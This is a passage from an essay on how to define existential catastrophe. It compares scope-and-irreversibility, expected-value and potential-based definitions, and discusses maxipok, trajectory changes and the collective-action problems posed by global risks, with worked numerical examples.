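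D₁ + D₂ < qH + (1 − q)L.

Now suppose that she will find out before the second period whether the benefit is high or low. If it is high, she goes on preserving the land. If it is low, she develops it then and gets D₂ instead of L. Preserving the land in the first period is now the better choice when

D₁ + D₂ < qH + (1 − q)D₂.

The right-hand side has grown by (1 − q)(D₂ − L), which is what she gains from being able to use the information when it comes. Economists call this the quasi-option value. The left-hand side has not changed, because the information is useless to her once she has developed the land. In some cases, therefore, she should preserve the land if she expects to learn more but develop it at once if she does not. This result does not require her to be risk-averse, since she compares only average benefits.

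The same reasoning applies to a dangerous act. Suppose a country can start using a new industrial chemical. With probability 0.9 the chemical is safe and brings a benefit of 10, in whatever unit one likes. With probability 0.1 it ruins the groundwater for good, at a loss of 80. The expected value of using it now is

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 80) = 9 − 8 = 1.

Alternatively, the country can wait a year for laboratory tests that will show for certain whether the chemical is safe. Waiting costs 1, so the benefit of a safe chemical falls from 10 to 9. If the chemical is dangerous, the country never uses it and loses nothing. The expected value of waiting is

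(0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × 0) = 8.1.

Waiting is much better, although the chemical is probably safe and using it at once has a positive expected value. But suppose that engineers could clean the groundwater completely, so that using a dangerous chemical and then undoing the damage would cost only 5 in all. Using it now would then yield

(0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 5) = 8.5,

which is better than waiting. In fact, using the chemical first and cleaning up if necessary is the better plan whenever the total loss from a dangerous chemical is less than 9. The chance that the chemical is dangerous is the same in both versions, and the only difference is whether people can correct the mistake. This is how the trial and error of ordinary life can be sensible when the errors are cheap to correct and reckless when they are not.

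Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived a similar rule for investments that a firm cannot undo. The firm should invest only when the cost of waiting exceeds the expected value of the information it would gain. In the example, waiting is better because the tests remove an expected loss of 8, while the delay reduces the expected benefit by only 0.9.

The result is less simple when people can reverse a change at some cost. Mäler finds that if restoring a resource costs a fixed amount per unit, the prospect of learning more is a reason to use less of it at first when the initial use is large, but more when the initial use is small. If the cost of restoration instead rises smoothly from zero, the prospect of learning always favours caution. He suggests that such differences may explain why scholars have disagreed about whether uncertainty about climate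 change is a reason to cut emissions more or less now. The result for irreversible changes is the better guide to harms from which recovery is very unlikely at any price.

Mäler also considers a change that might be irreversible. In his model, even if people expect no new information, they should make a smaller change than they would if they knew they could reverse it, and a smaller one still as the probability of irreversibility rises. This eases the problem of two nearly identical disasters on either side of the threshold, because caution can increase gradually with the chance that humanity will not recover, and a policy maker does not need to know whether that chance is 94 or 96 per cent before taking precautions.

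### When waiting does not help

Waiting has this value only if people learn something by it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, makes this explicit in its account of cost-benefit analysis: besides uncertainty and irreversibility, there has to be an opportunity to gather new information. If the country with the new chemical waits a year without running any tests and then uses it anyway, the expected value is

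(0.9 × 9) − (0.1 × 80) = 0.1,

which is worse than using it at once. The tests do not have to be perfect, however. If they never condemn a safe chemical but detect only one dangerous chemical in eight, waiting yields 1.1, which is still slightly better than acting immediately.

The information must also be available without running the risk. The tests are useful because they take place in a laboratory and do not affect the groundwater. Before the first atomic test, physicists could use calculations to study whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But suppose some people propose a world government with irrevocable powers, and others doubt that it would stay benevolent. History offers some evidence, but the only direct way to find out is to set the government up, and then it would be too late to act on the answer. In Mäler's model, information arrives whatever people do, so the model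 leaves out such cases. Where people can learn only by running the risk, waiting to learn more has no special value, and they have to decide whether to take the risk.

Sunstein adds that both cutting emissions and delaying may cause irreversible losses. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the investment in a power station to replace fossil fuels cannot be fully recovered, and a nuclear station may bring irreversible dangers of its own. Sunstein therefore thinks that policymakers have to compare how likely and how large the losses are on each side. For climate change, he concludes that the losses from delay justify greater investment in cutting emissions.

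The economists' result therefore doesn't imply that we should do nothing. The judge Richard Posner, whom Sunstein discusses, described cutting emissions now as buying an option to stop or slow warming more cheaply later. Here acting early keeps choices open. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, waiting until nobody could deflect it would be the irreversible choice.

A common argument for delay is that future generations will probably be richer and know more, so they will be better able to deal with the problems they face. The economist Thomas Schelling argued on similar grounds that present generations should not pay for the problems of future ones. The argument has some force for a slow and limited harm but none for extinction, because it assumes that future generations will exist. It is not much stronger for a permanent dictatorship, where the dictators might hold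 the wealth and knowledge.

### Why the harm must also be severe

Sunstein raises the more basic difficulty that every loss is irreversible in some sense, because time runs in only one direction. If a couple spends July in Greece, they can never spend that July anywhere else. If a government builds a highway in New York State in May, it can remove the road later, but it can't use the land for something else that May. Whether an act is irreversible therefore depends on how one describes it, and every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough as what happened at that exact time.

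This is a good objection to calling a loss irreversible without saying what people cannot get back. It is less of a problem for a definition of existential catastrophe, which can specify that recovery means humanity still exists and most people again have a real chance of a good life. A lost holiday does not prevent recovery in this sense.

Even when clearly described, irreversibility alone does not make a loss important. Sunstein's examples are a wisdom tooth and an extremely small forest with no wildlife. Nobody can put the tooth back, but that does not justify a special policy to protect wisdom teeth. He says that irreversibility matters at first glance as "a kind of amplifier", making a serious harm worse. He explains that American courts treat it similarly when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops an action until the case is decided. The harm must be serious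 as well as irreparable.

A definition of existential risk that mentioned only scope and irreversibility would be too broad. Suppose the last beetle of some obscure species dies. Nobody can bring the species back, so no later generation will see it alive. The loss is irreversible for everyone and would meet the definition, yet it makes almost nobody's life noticeably worse.

Calling the loss of a beetle species trivial may seem callous. Sunstein argues that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that it was unique and that no amount of money could replace it. That may be true of the beetle, but he adds that something can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable, and people who care deeply about beetles can accept that losing one species is not comparable to the end of humanity.

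The beetle's extinction passes the test of scope because it deprives everyone of the same thing. The only reason to deny that it affects everyone is that the effect is so small. That is a judgement about severity, and it is clearer to make severity a separate condition.

Severity must then refer to how each person fares, because adding up small losses over enough people can make the total look enormous for almost anything. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people will live in the future and that the beetle would have been worth one cent to each of them. The total loss would be 100 trillion dollars, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. A definition based on the total would put the loss of the beetle in the same class as a ruinous war, although no one would lose more than a cent.

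Bostrom's account of terminal harm supplies most of the condition needed here. It covers people who die and people who lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. However, a regime that controlled every school could raise children to aspire only to what it allowed, and by that standard they would lose little. A good life seems a better standard, even though people disagree about what a good life is. The condition also has to cover the generations that extinction would prevent from living, since no one would be there to fare badly. Readers who think people who never exist cannot lose anything will have to rely on the harm to those alive at the time.

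With these changes, the scope-and-irreversibility definition reads as follows. An event is an existential catastrophe if and only if:

1. **Scope:** it affects practically all of humanity, including the generations who would otherwise have lived.
2. **Severity:** it kills the people it affects, prevents them from ever living, or takes away most of their chance of a good life.
3. **Irreversibility:** once it has happened, the chance that humanity will ever recover is below a stated threshold, such as 5 per cent.

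The beetle fails the severity condition. The ten-year empire fails the irreversibility condition, assuming it had from the start a reasonable chance of falling. The dictatorship with only a slim chance of escape meets all three conditions. Ageing does not count as existential, because humanity never reaches a state from which it would need to recover.

One last case from Greaves, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, falls outside the definition. In this case, a powerful sadist creates more people in this century than the expected number who will live after the year 2200, and tortures them all their lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, but with enough victims it could reduce the expected value of the future as much as extinction would. She suggests that one might want to require permanence to exclude it.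 The condition of irreversibility also excludes it, because humanity recovers. This doesn't imply that the torture is less bad than extinction, since a catastrophe that humanity recovers from could still be worse than one that nobody can put right afterwards.

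## How the standard longtermist definitions differ

The scope-and-irreversibility definition is based on what a catastrophe does to people, while longtermist definitions are usually based on what humanity stands to lose. Longtermists hold that today's most important decisions matter chiefly for their effects on the distant future. They have variously defined an existential catastrophe as premature extinction, the loss of humanity's potential, or the loss of much of the expected value of its future. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would meet all three definitions. The definitions differ in whether they include collapses from which people may recover, and futures in which people live contentedly but achieve far less than they could have.

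### Extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, begin with the simplest definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends our line of descendants. They like it because it draws a natural boundary that everyone understands. They recommend saying "extinction risk" wherever that term will do, since "existential risk" is jargon.

They object with a hypothetical case in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. But humanity had already lost most of its future when the regime took power, and some disaster was bound to wipe it out eventually.

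Greaves adds a case in which humanity dies out no sooner than it otherwise would have. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, so that far fewer people live in each generation. The total loss of welfare could still be comparable to that of an early extinction.

Some people doubt that extinction would be so bad, for instance because they give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Greaves thinks even they can use the concept of an existential catastrophe, because they would probably apply it to a permanent worldwide tyranny. The extinction definition doesn't suit them, since it leaves out such a tyranny and counts extinction as a catastrophe.

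### Potential

Bostrom's 2013 definition covers both premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. In a passage quoted in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of other animals or the environment.

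These definitions handle the supervolcano story well, because the regime destroys humanity's potential on the day it becomes secure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord then change the story to give people a slight chance of escape. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe is now awkward, because people have the same reasons as before to prevent it. Calling it one is also awkward, because if people later escape and recover, the loss of potential was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that potential comes in degrees and that a definition should allow for this.

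### Expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world, so people with different moral views can interpret the definition differently.

Greaves also considers leaving out "expected", so that the term covers any event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future. A trivial act could then be an existential catastrophe. For example, helping a stranger across the road would be one if the delay affected which people were later born and one of them set up a permanent world dictatorship a century afterwards. She finds this result only a little strange, since nobody could have foreseen the consequences and nobody would have had a reason to prevent the act.

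Requiring a catastrophe to be terrible in itself, and not merely to lead to something terrible, would exclude extinction, because most of the loss from extinction is the future that would have followed. A definition based on expected value avoids the problem more simply. Helping a stranger across the road does not lower any reasonable estimate of how well the future will go, so it would not count as a catastrophe even if it happened to lead to something terrible.

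Greaves turns the idea into a formula. Let V be the value of a possible future, and let p be the probabilities of the different futures before we suppose that the event happens. Let q be the probabilities on the supposition that it does happen, and x the probabilities on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if and only if

E(V, p) − E(V, q) > α[E(V, p) − E(V, x)],

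where E(V, p) is the expected value of V under the probabilities p, and α is a large fraction such as 0.5 or 0.9. In words, the event must destroy more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would destroy. The imagined extinction is painless so that the yardstick measures only the loss of the future, without the suffering of the people who die. And because both sides of the formula are differences, nobody has to decide what would count as a world of zero value.

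The formula works only if extinction would be a loss. Suppose someone expects the future to contain so much suffering that its value is −10, compared with 0 for extinction. If α is one half, the right-hand side is −5. An event that changes nothing causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −5. Any such event would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, while extinction, with a "loss" of −10, would not. Greaves explicitly assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and says that people who disagree would need a different benchmark.

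### When a collapse counts

Suppose that the future has an expected value of 100 and that extinction would reduce it to 0. Civilisation then collapses. If humanity recovers, which has probability r, the future is again worth 100. If not, it is worth 5. The expected value after the collapse is

100r + 5(1 − r) = 5 + 95r,

so the collapse has destroyed 95(1 − r). On Greaves's formula, it is an existential catastrophe when

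95(1 − r) > 100α, or r < 1 − α/0.95.

With α at one half, the collapse counts if the chance of recovery is below about 47 per cent. A definition that requires a chance below 5 per cent excludes about nine-tenths of that range, including a collapse from which humanity has a 20 per cent chance of recovering.

However, much of this disagreement depends on the choice of α. If α is 0.9, the collapse counts only when r is below about 5.3 per cent, so the two definitions almost coincide. If α is 0.95 or more, no collapse of this kind counts, even if recovery is impossible, because the survivors' subsistence farming still preserves 5 per cent of the value.

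A more basic difference is that the expected-value formula weighs the severity of the collapse against the chance of recovery. Suppose the survivors would have a future worth 40 even if they never recovered. The loss is then 60(1 − r), and with α at one half the collapse counts only if r is below about 17 per cent. If that future is worth 60, the collapse never counts. Under the scope-and-irreversibility definition, severity and the chance of recovery are separate conditions, so even a very severe collapse does not qualify on severity alone.

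The trade-off is an advantage when deciding how hard to try to prevent a collapse. A government would be making a serious mistake if it ignored a 60 per cent chance of losing almost everything because humanity had a 40 per cent chance of recovering. The separate condition gives a clearer answer about whether people can rely on putting things right afterwards.

The expected-value definition also allows one existential catastrophe to follow another. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that two have happened if a regime takes over and people later lose their slight chance of escape. Suppose life under the regime is worth nothing and people have a 1 per cent chance of escaping to a future worth 100. The takeover reduces the expected value from 100 to 1, and losing the chance of escape removes all the remaining value. But if life under the regime is worth 5, the expected value after the takeover is 5.95,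 and losing the chance of escape removes only 0.95, or 16 per cent. So the second catastrophe depends on the assumption that life under the regime is worth almost nothing.

### Three readings of "potential"

Greaves argues that the best definition based on potential is equivalent to the expected-value definition. She considers three possible meanings of "potential", which give different results for a collapse with a 20 per cent chance of recovery.

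Humanity's potential could mean the value of the best future still possible. Since recovery is possible, the collapse leaves that potential at 100. A slim chance of recovery then counts as much as certain recovery, as in the case of the dictatorship with a slim chance of escape.

Humanity's potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity behaves as well as it can. Suppose the survivors would have a 90 per cent chance of recovering if they cooperated perfectly. Humanity's potential is then 5 + (95 × 0.9) = 90.5, and the collapse has destroyed less than a tenth of it. But, as with dictatorships, nobody expects everyone to behave that well.

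Finally, potential could mean expected value. The collapse then reduces it from 100 to 24, which seems a fair measure of what has happened. Since this reading works best, Greaves thinks it is less confusing to say "expected value" and leave "potential" out of the official definition.

She is persuasive about collapses and tyrannies, where people care about the chance of recovery. But in ordinary speech, a gifted child can have great potential and very little chance of fulfilling it. Suppose humanity has a 4 per cent chance of a magnificent future worth 100, and will otherwise have a modest future worth 5. The expected value is (0.04 × 100) + (0.96 × 5) = 8.8. An event that rules out the magnificent future reduces this to 5, a loss of 43 per cent, so it would not count if α is one half. Yet someone who thinks of potential as what humanity could achieve would say that humanity has lost nearly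 all of its potential.

### Finding out about a catastrophe

In *Secret lock-in*, only the inner circle knows that the dictatorship is permanent. Suppose everyone else had put the chance of permanence at 10 per cent and expected a full recovery otherwise. With the values from the collapse, the expected value of their future was (0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 5) = 90.5. When they find conclusive evidence that the regime is permanent, the expected value falls to 5.

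Whether this discovery is an existential catastrophe depends on how one calculates q from p in Greaves's formula. The usual method is conditioning, which discards every possibility in which the event does not happen and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In nearly all the possibilities in which people discover that the regime is permanent, it is permanent. Under this method, the discovery therefore destroys about 94 per cent of the expected value and counts as an existential catastrophe.

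Greaves would prefer to say that the discovery is evidence that a catastrophe had already happened. She therefore uses counterfactual imaging, a method from decision theory that counts only what an event would cause. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm but does not cause one, and discovering that the regime is permanent likewise does not make it permanent. Imaging leaves the chance that the regime is permanent at 10 per cent and the expected value at 90.5, by giving weight to possibilities in which the evidence is misleading and the regime could still fall.

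She doesn't think conditioning would lead people to waste resources on preventing the discovery. They could hardly reduce their chance of learning the worst without also reducing their chance of getting good news. The choice between the two methods matters mainly for describing events correctly.

The expected-value definition has a related problem with catastrophes that everybody already knows about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010. By 2023 the takeover is part of the evidence, so supposing it happened changes no probabilities, and the formula gives a loss of zero. Greaves suggests using the evidence people had before the takeover. This gives the right answer, but it means an event is an existential catastrophe only relative to a time and a body of evidence. The scope-and-irreversibility definition avoids this if it uses objective chances.

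### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares how the definitions classify six events. The expected-value column uses an α of one half and does not yet require the loss to be permanent. The last column uses a recovery threshold of 5 per cent.

| Event | Premature extinction | Loss of potential (Bostrom) | Loss of expected value | Scope and irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out next year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
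| A collapse with a 20 per cent chance of recovery | No | Unclear | Yes | No |
| A dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People discover that it is permanent | No | No | Yes by conditioning, no by imaging | No |
| Astronomical suffering that ends by 2200 | No | No | Yes | No |
| A contented humanity stagnates for ever | No | Yes | Depends on what was likely otherwise | No, if each generation's lives are good |

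The table refers to the suffering of the sadist's victims in *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. Greaves's preferred definition requires the loss of expected value to be permanent so that it excludes such cases.

But even the sadist's damage is permanent in one sense. If we count the value of the future from the 2020s onwards, the total will always include the torture. Greaves therefore distinguishes another sense, in which we recalculate the value of the remaining future from each later date. From 2201 onwards, the future is as good as it would have been without the sadist, so in this sense the loss is not permanent.

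Nobody can know just after a takeover how long it will last, so permanence should be judged by the probabilities at the time of the event. A loss should count as permanent if, on those probabilities, the expected value of the future from every later date onward has fallen by a large fraction. The tyranny with a one in a thousand chance of falling each year would not meet this test, because it would almost certainly fall eventually. Understood this way, permanence brings the expected-value definition much closer to one based on irreversibility.

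### The contented humanity

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. This is when humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, by which he means roughly the highest productivity and control over nature that people could feasibly achieve. It includes both a collapse from which nobody recovers and a plateau. Suppose people cure the worst diseases and live in peace, free from oppression and mostly glad to be alive, but never advance beyond something like today's technology. On Bostrom's definition this is still an existential catastrophe, because humanity has permanently lost most of what it could have become.

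On the expected-value definition, whether the plateau counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what else was likely. Settling for it could destroy most of the expected value if people had a good chance of spreading to other planets and living far better lives, but it destroys little if they were always likely to stop there. The answer also depends on population ethics, since much of the value of spreading to other planets would lie in the lives of extra people.

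Cotton-Barratt and Ord also think Bostrom's definition is odd because it compares the future with the most optimistic outcome humanity could reach, so merely failing to achieve something wonderful becomes a catastrophe. They think it is more natural to speak of events than of things that never happen. Greaves notes that the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet could likewise count as an event, but humanity's failure ever to build one could not. But a law that made such settlements much less likely would be an event and could count as an existential catastrophe.

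A definition based on harm to people doesn't have to include the plateau, because everyone in it has a good life. But someone might object that the scope-and-irreversibility definition counts people who would never be born because of extinction. If those people matter, so do the people who would have lived on other planets, who might vastly outnumber all those who will ever live on Earth.

The definition can avoid this problem only by counting generations instead of every possible person. Extinction leaves no later generation, while on the plateau each generation is followed by another that can carry on. Counting generations fits the reason for including later ones, which was to distinguish the end of humanity from the deaths of its present members. It will not satisfy people who regard every good life that never begins as a loss of the same kind. For them the plateau may be nearly as bad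 as extinction, so they have reason to prefer Bostrom's definition.

But "catastrophe" seems the wrong word for the plateau. One can think it a great pity that humanity stopped exploring without classing it with the murder of everyone alive. The choice of word also matters in practice, because a government that treated contentment as a catastrophe might claim emergency powers to force people out of it.

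### Describing and evaluating

A descriptive definition specifies what happens in an existential catastrophe, such as premature extinction, without calling it bad. Applying the expected-value definition, however, requires deciding how good different futures would be. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have some advantages. Scientists may find one easier to use where their field discourages value judgements, and disagreements about values also affect it differently.

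Greaves is not convinced that either point favours a descriptive definition. Scientists could use an evaluative definition to decide which events are worth studying, then describe those events, such as a dictatorship secured by AI, in neutral terms. A descriptive definition also does not remove disagreement about values. Under it, people with different values might agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad those events would be, whereas under an evaluative definition they might agree about the badness but disagree about which events qualify. She sees no clear advantage in having one disagreement rather than the other.

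She is more sympathetic to what she calls "going descriptive", which means starting with an evaluative definition and then adding or substituting descriptive terms that pick out the important real cases. Requiring permanence is one example, and she mentions that one could also require irreversibility. The resulting definition is narrower but more informative. It also depends on the values and factual beliefs of whoever chose the terms, and someone with different beliefs may think it leaves out important cases.

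The scope-and-irreversibility definition is best read as an attempt to rely less on disputed value judgments. Whether a disaster would affect nearly everyone and how likely recovery would be are mostly factual questions, although choosing the threshold is not. Severity is explicitly a value judgment because it refers to a good life. But people can usually agree that slavery and starvation deprive someone of a good life without agreeing on how much a galaxy full of happy people would be worth.

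The drawback is that the definition cannot rank catastrophes. A government that knows an event is irreversible and affects everyone knows it cannot count on repairing the damage, but it still needs another basis for deciding whether to spend its money on preventing that event or a temporary disaster that would cause more suffering.

### Maxipok

Bostrom proposed maxipok, a rule for setting priorities. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone using the rule to decide between two projects would choose the one that reduces existential risk more. He separately argued that utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

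From the beginning, Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, and acknowledged that people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. The rule applies when someone is pursuing the good impartially, so it does not cover what people owe their children or whether they may break a promise. He also distinguished maxipok from maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst-case outcome. Since humanity might go extinct whatever people do, the worst case is always extinction, and maximin would imply that people should enjoy themselves until then.

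*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He added that it is less useful if they vary continuously from one extreme to the other.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, had already questioned how much value is at stake. One mistake he identifies is ignoring background risk, the danger that remains after people have dealt with the present one. Suppose each century humanity survives has a value of 1, and each carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + ... = 4. Removing all the risk from this century raises it to 5, a gain of only one century's worth of value.

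If the risk in later centuries is instead one in a thousand, removing this century's risk raises the expected value from 800 to 1,000. The benefit is therefore very large only if later centuries are much safer. This weakens the case for maxipok but doesn't show that any other aim should come first.

### Better futures

The newer critics accept that the distant future matters greatly but deny that avoiding catastrophe is the only important way to improve it. *Better Futures*, an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes "Surviving", the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity avoids that loss. Multiplying the two gives the expected value of the future, if one treats the value after a near-total loss as zero.

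Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but would achieve on average only 10 per cent of the best feasible value if it survives. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, while doubling the value achieved after survival would raise it to 16 per cent. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Introducing Better Futures* that improving the futures in which humanity survives, which he calls Flourishing, is the larger and more neglected problem, though probably the harder one to make progress on. He gives work on survival and work on Flourishing similar priority.

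Part of this disagreement with Bostrom is about terminology. If humanity settled permanently for a tenth of what it could achieve, a follower of Bostrom could call that a drastic loss of potential and therefore an existential catastrophe. Maxipok would then already cover much of what MacAskill wants to improve, but not smaller permanent changes, which are the subject of MacAskill and Assadi's paper.

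Their main example is *Strong World Government*. Advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone. Forming a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from such an attack this century from 1 per cent to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable for ever. If a future without the government would be worth 100, the expected values are:

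- without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with the world government: 1 × 95 = 95

Under maxipok, governments should choose the worse option. MacAskill and Assadi separate the two effects with a formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it. Writing P₀ and K₀ for the situation if nobody acts, and P₁ and K₁ for the situation after some action, the change in expected value is

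(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

They call the left-hand term the existential impact and the right-hand term the trajectory impact. For the world government, the existential impact is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the total is −4. The government would be worth having only if it reduced risk by more than 5 percentage points. Someone who valued diversity and freedom more highly would require a larger reduction.

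### Are most futures either very good or nearly worthless?

Maxipok would still be a good guide if cases like this were very rare. MacAskill and Assadi use "Dichotomy" for the view that almost all likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that people can't bring about a future in between. If Dichotomy were true, nearly all the good anyone could do for the distant future would come from preventing existential catastrophe.

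Bostrom's reason for believing something like this was that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible path over time. Wealth could help, because as people become extremely rich, they run out of ways to benefit themselves and may spend almost everything else on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that people can also want endless wealth for its own sake, or want to be richer than everyone else, and that those who do try to do good may be mistaken about what it is. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.

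Another possible reason is that value has an upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. A peaceful world of a hundred billion free and happy people already seems to have much of the value any future could have. But there seems to be no similar limit on how bad suffering can be, since suffering with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. On this view, even a minute chance of suffering on an interstellar scale could outweigh all the possible good, and people might have reason to hope for extinction rather than follow maxipok.

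Alternatively, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, so that a civilisation that missed it would achieve very little by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided, and the evidence they consider is mixed. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But straw polls suggest that few people would accept an even chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best experiences, which is some evidence against such large differences in value.

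Their more general argument doesn't require an answer. Groups with different values might divide the available resources, and the value of the future would then depend on how much each group controlled. If a group that would create an excellent society held a third of the resources, the value of the future might be about a third of the maximum. Increasing that group's share slightly would improve the future slightly, without preventing any catastrophe. This seems the best objection to Dichotomy, because it requires only lasting disagreement, which is already common.

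A defender of maxipok could reply that smaller changes do not last. Empires fall and moral views change, so over millions of years only extinction might have a permanent effect. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this would support maximising the chance of survival, not maxipok, because dictatorships would fade too. They also think smaller changes could last. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself exactly and checking the copies against the original. Settlers of distant star systems might be able to defend them for ever against much stronger attackers. MacAskill and Assadi think some lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction.

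These are conjectures about technology that does not yet exist, and they support the claim that something is possible much better than the claim that it is likely. But the same is true of conjectures about the permanent dictatorship that longtermists already count as an existential catastrophe. Anyone who takes that danger seriously has to accept that less terrible institutions might become permanent by the same means.

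MacAskill and Assadi propose replacing maxipok with attention to "grand challenges", events around which people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. These include far more than catastrophes, such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space. This approach also requires people to compare futures that differ only slightly in value, and they are likely to disagree about which is better. A liberal and a religious traditionalist may want very different societies a thousand years from now, but both have reason to prevent a pandemic that would leave no society at all. They can therefore agree more easily on avoiding catastrophe, as long as they also consider what each way of avoiding it would require them to give up.

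## Why risks of this kind call for collective action

People can agree that a catastrophe must not happen and still leave the work of preventing it to somebody else. When Bostrom listed the features that set existential risks apart in 2002, he included the futility of trial and error. He also included the fact that reducing these risks is a global public good, a benefit that reaches everyone in the world whether or not they paid for it, and that one person's enjoyment does not use up. These two points correspond roughly to irreversibility and scope, and together they suggest an argument for collective action:

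1. An existential catastrophe would affect practically everyone, so a precaution against it protects everyone, including people who contributed nothing.
2. Anyone who pays for the precaution therefore gets only a small part of the benefit, and people who decide separately will take too few precautions.
3. After the catastrophe, nobody can learn from the mistake, compensate the victims or punish those responsible, so nobody can make up for having done too little.
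4. To be adequately protected, people therefore have to act together and in advance.

People need to cooperate worldwide against an existential risk because of its scope, and they need to do so before they have seen the harm because it is irreversible. Some risks have only one of these features. The thinning of the ozone layer affected the whole world, so countries had to cooperate, but they could wait until scientists had found the damage. A failing dam may threaten one valley with irreversible harm, so somebody has to repair it in time, but the valley's own government can do that.

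### What a precaution is worth to one state

Suppose the world consists of 200 equal states, and a measure against a catastrophe costs $40 billion and is worth $20 billion to each state. A state that bought it alone would lose $20 billion, so none does. Yet the total benefit is $4 trillion, a hundred times the cost. If all the states shared the cost equally, each would pay $0.2 billion and be $19.8 billion better off. But a state that left the other 199 to pay would be $20 billion better off, so each has a reason to hold back, which economists call free-riding.

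In the example, an agreement among a few of the 200 states would be enough. Three of them could pay 13.3 each and still gain 6.7 each, although each would rather that three others paid.

The assumption that the states are equal also matters. A state with a share *s* of the total benefit gains from buying the measure alone whenever the total benefit is more than 1/*s* times the cost. One of 200 equal states would gain only if the measure returned more than 200 times its cost. China and India each have about a sixth of the world's people, so if the benefit is proportional to population, either would gain by paying the whole cost of 40. Large states reduce the problem but don't remove it, since neither China nor India would gain from buying alone a measure that returned only five times its cost.

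*Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary on the climate talks in Bali, gives the example of national defence, which a government can fund by taxing everyone who benefits. It points out that no world government exists to do the same for all of humanity.

Even perfect cooperation among states would leave out future generations. In the Australian Treasury's public lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the speaker notes that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Suppose nine-tenths of a precaution's benefit would go to people not yet born. If all 200 states acted as one but counted only the benefit to their present citizens, they would turn the precaution down even if its total benefit were nine times its cost. *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (2022) models both the harm countries do to each other and the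 harm present generations do to future ones, and finds important limits on what climate agreements can achieve even in the best circumstances.

People now alive have enough at stake themselves to act against existential risk. In the economist Jones's model of the danger from AI, spending 1 per cent of national income a year to reduce that danger is sometimes justified even if future generations count for nothing. The present generation could do much more out of self-interest alone if its members acted together.

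### Why the agreement has to come first

States often cooperate only after their failure to do so has led to disaster. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. They cannot count on being able to respond this way after an existential catastrophe.

The agreement also has to prohibit dangerous conduct, such as running an unsafe laboratory, because inspectors can find a breach and a court can punish it before a catastrophe happens. Such rules are harder to negotiate because the people they restrict can truthfully say they have hurt nobody.

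### Many small chances

People also need to coordinate when many of them are each doing something slightly dangerous. Suppose that each of *N* independent actors, such as laboratories working on a deadly pathogen, has a probability *p* of causing the disaster. The probability that at least one of them causes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each actor independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one will do so is about 18 per cent for 20 actors and about 87 per cent for 200. If the actors are laboratories, each director could honestly say that her own was 99 per cent safe. To keep the combined risk to 1 per cent, each of the 200 laboratories would have to reduce its own risk to about one in 20,000. A director who considered only her own laboratory would have no reason to choose that standard.

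If one of 200 laboratories has an irreversible accident, the other 199 cannot learn from it, so the relevant risk is the chance of even one accident among all 200.
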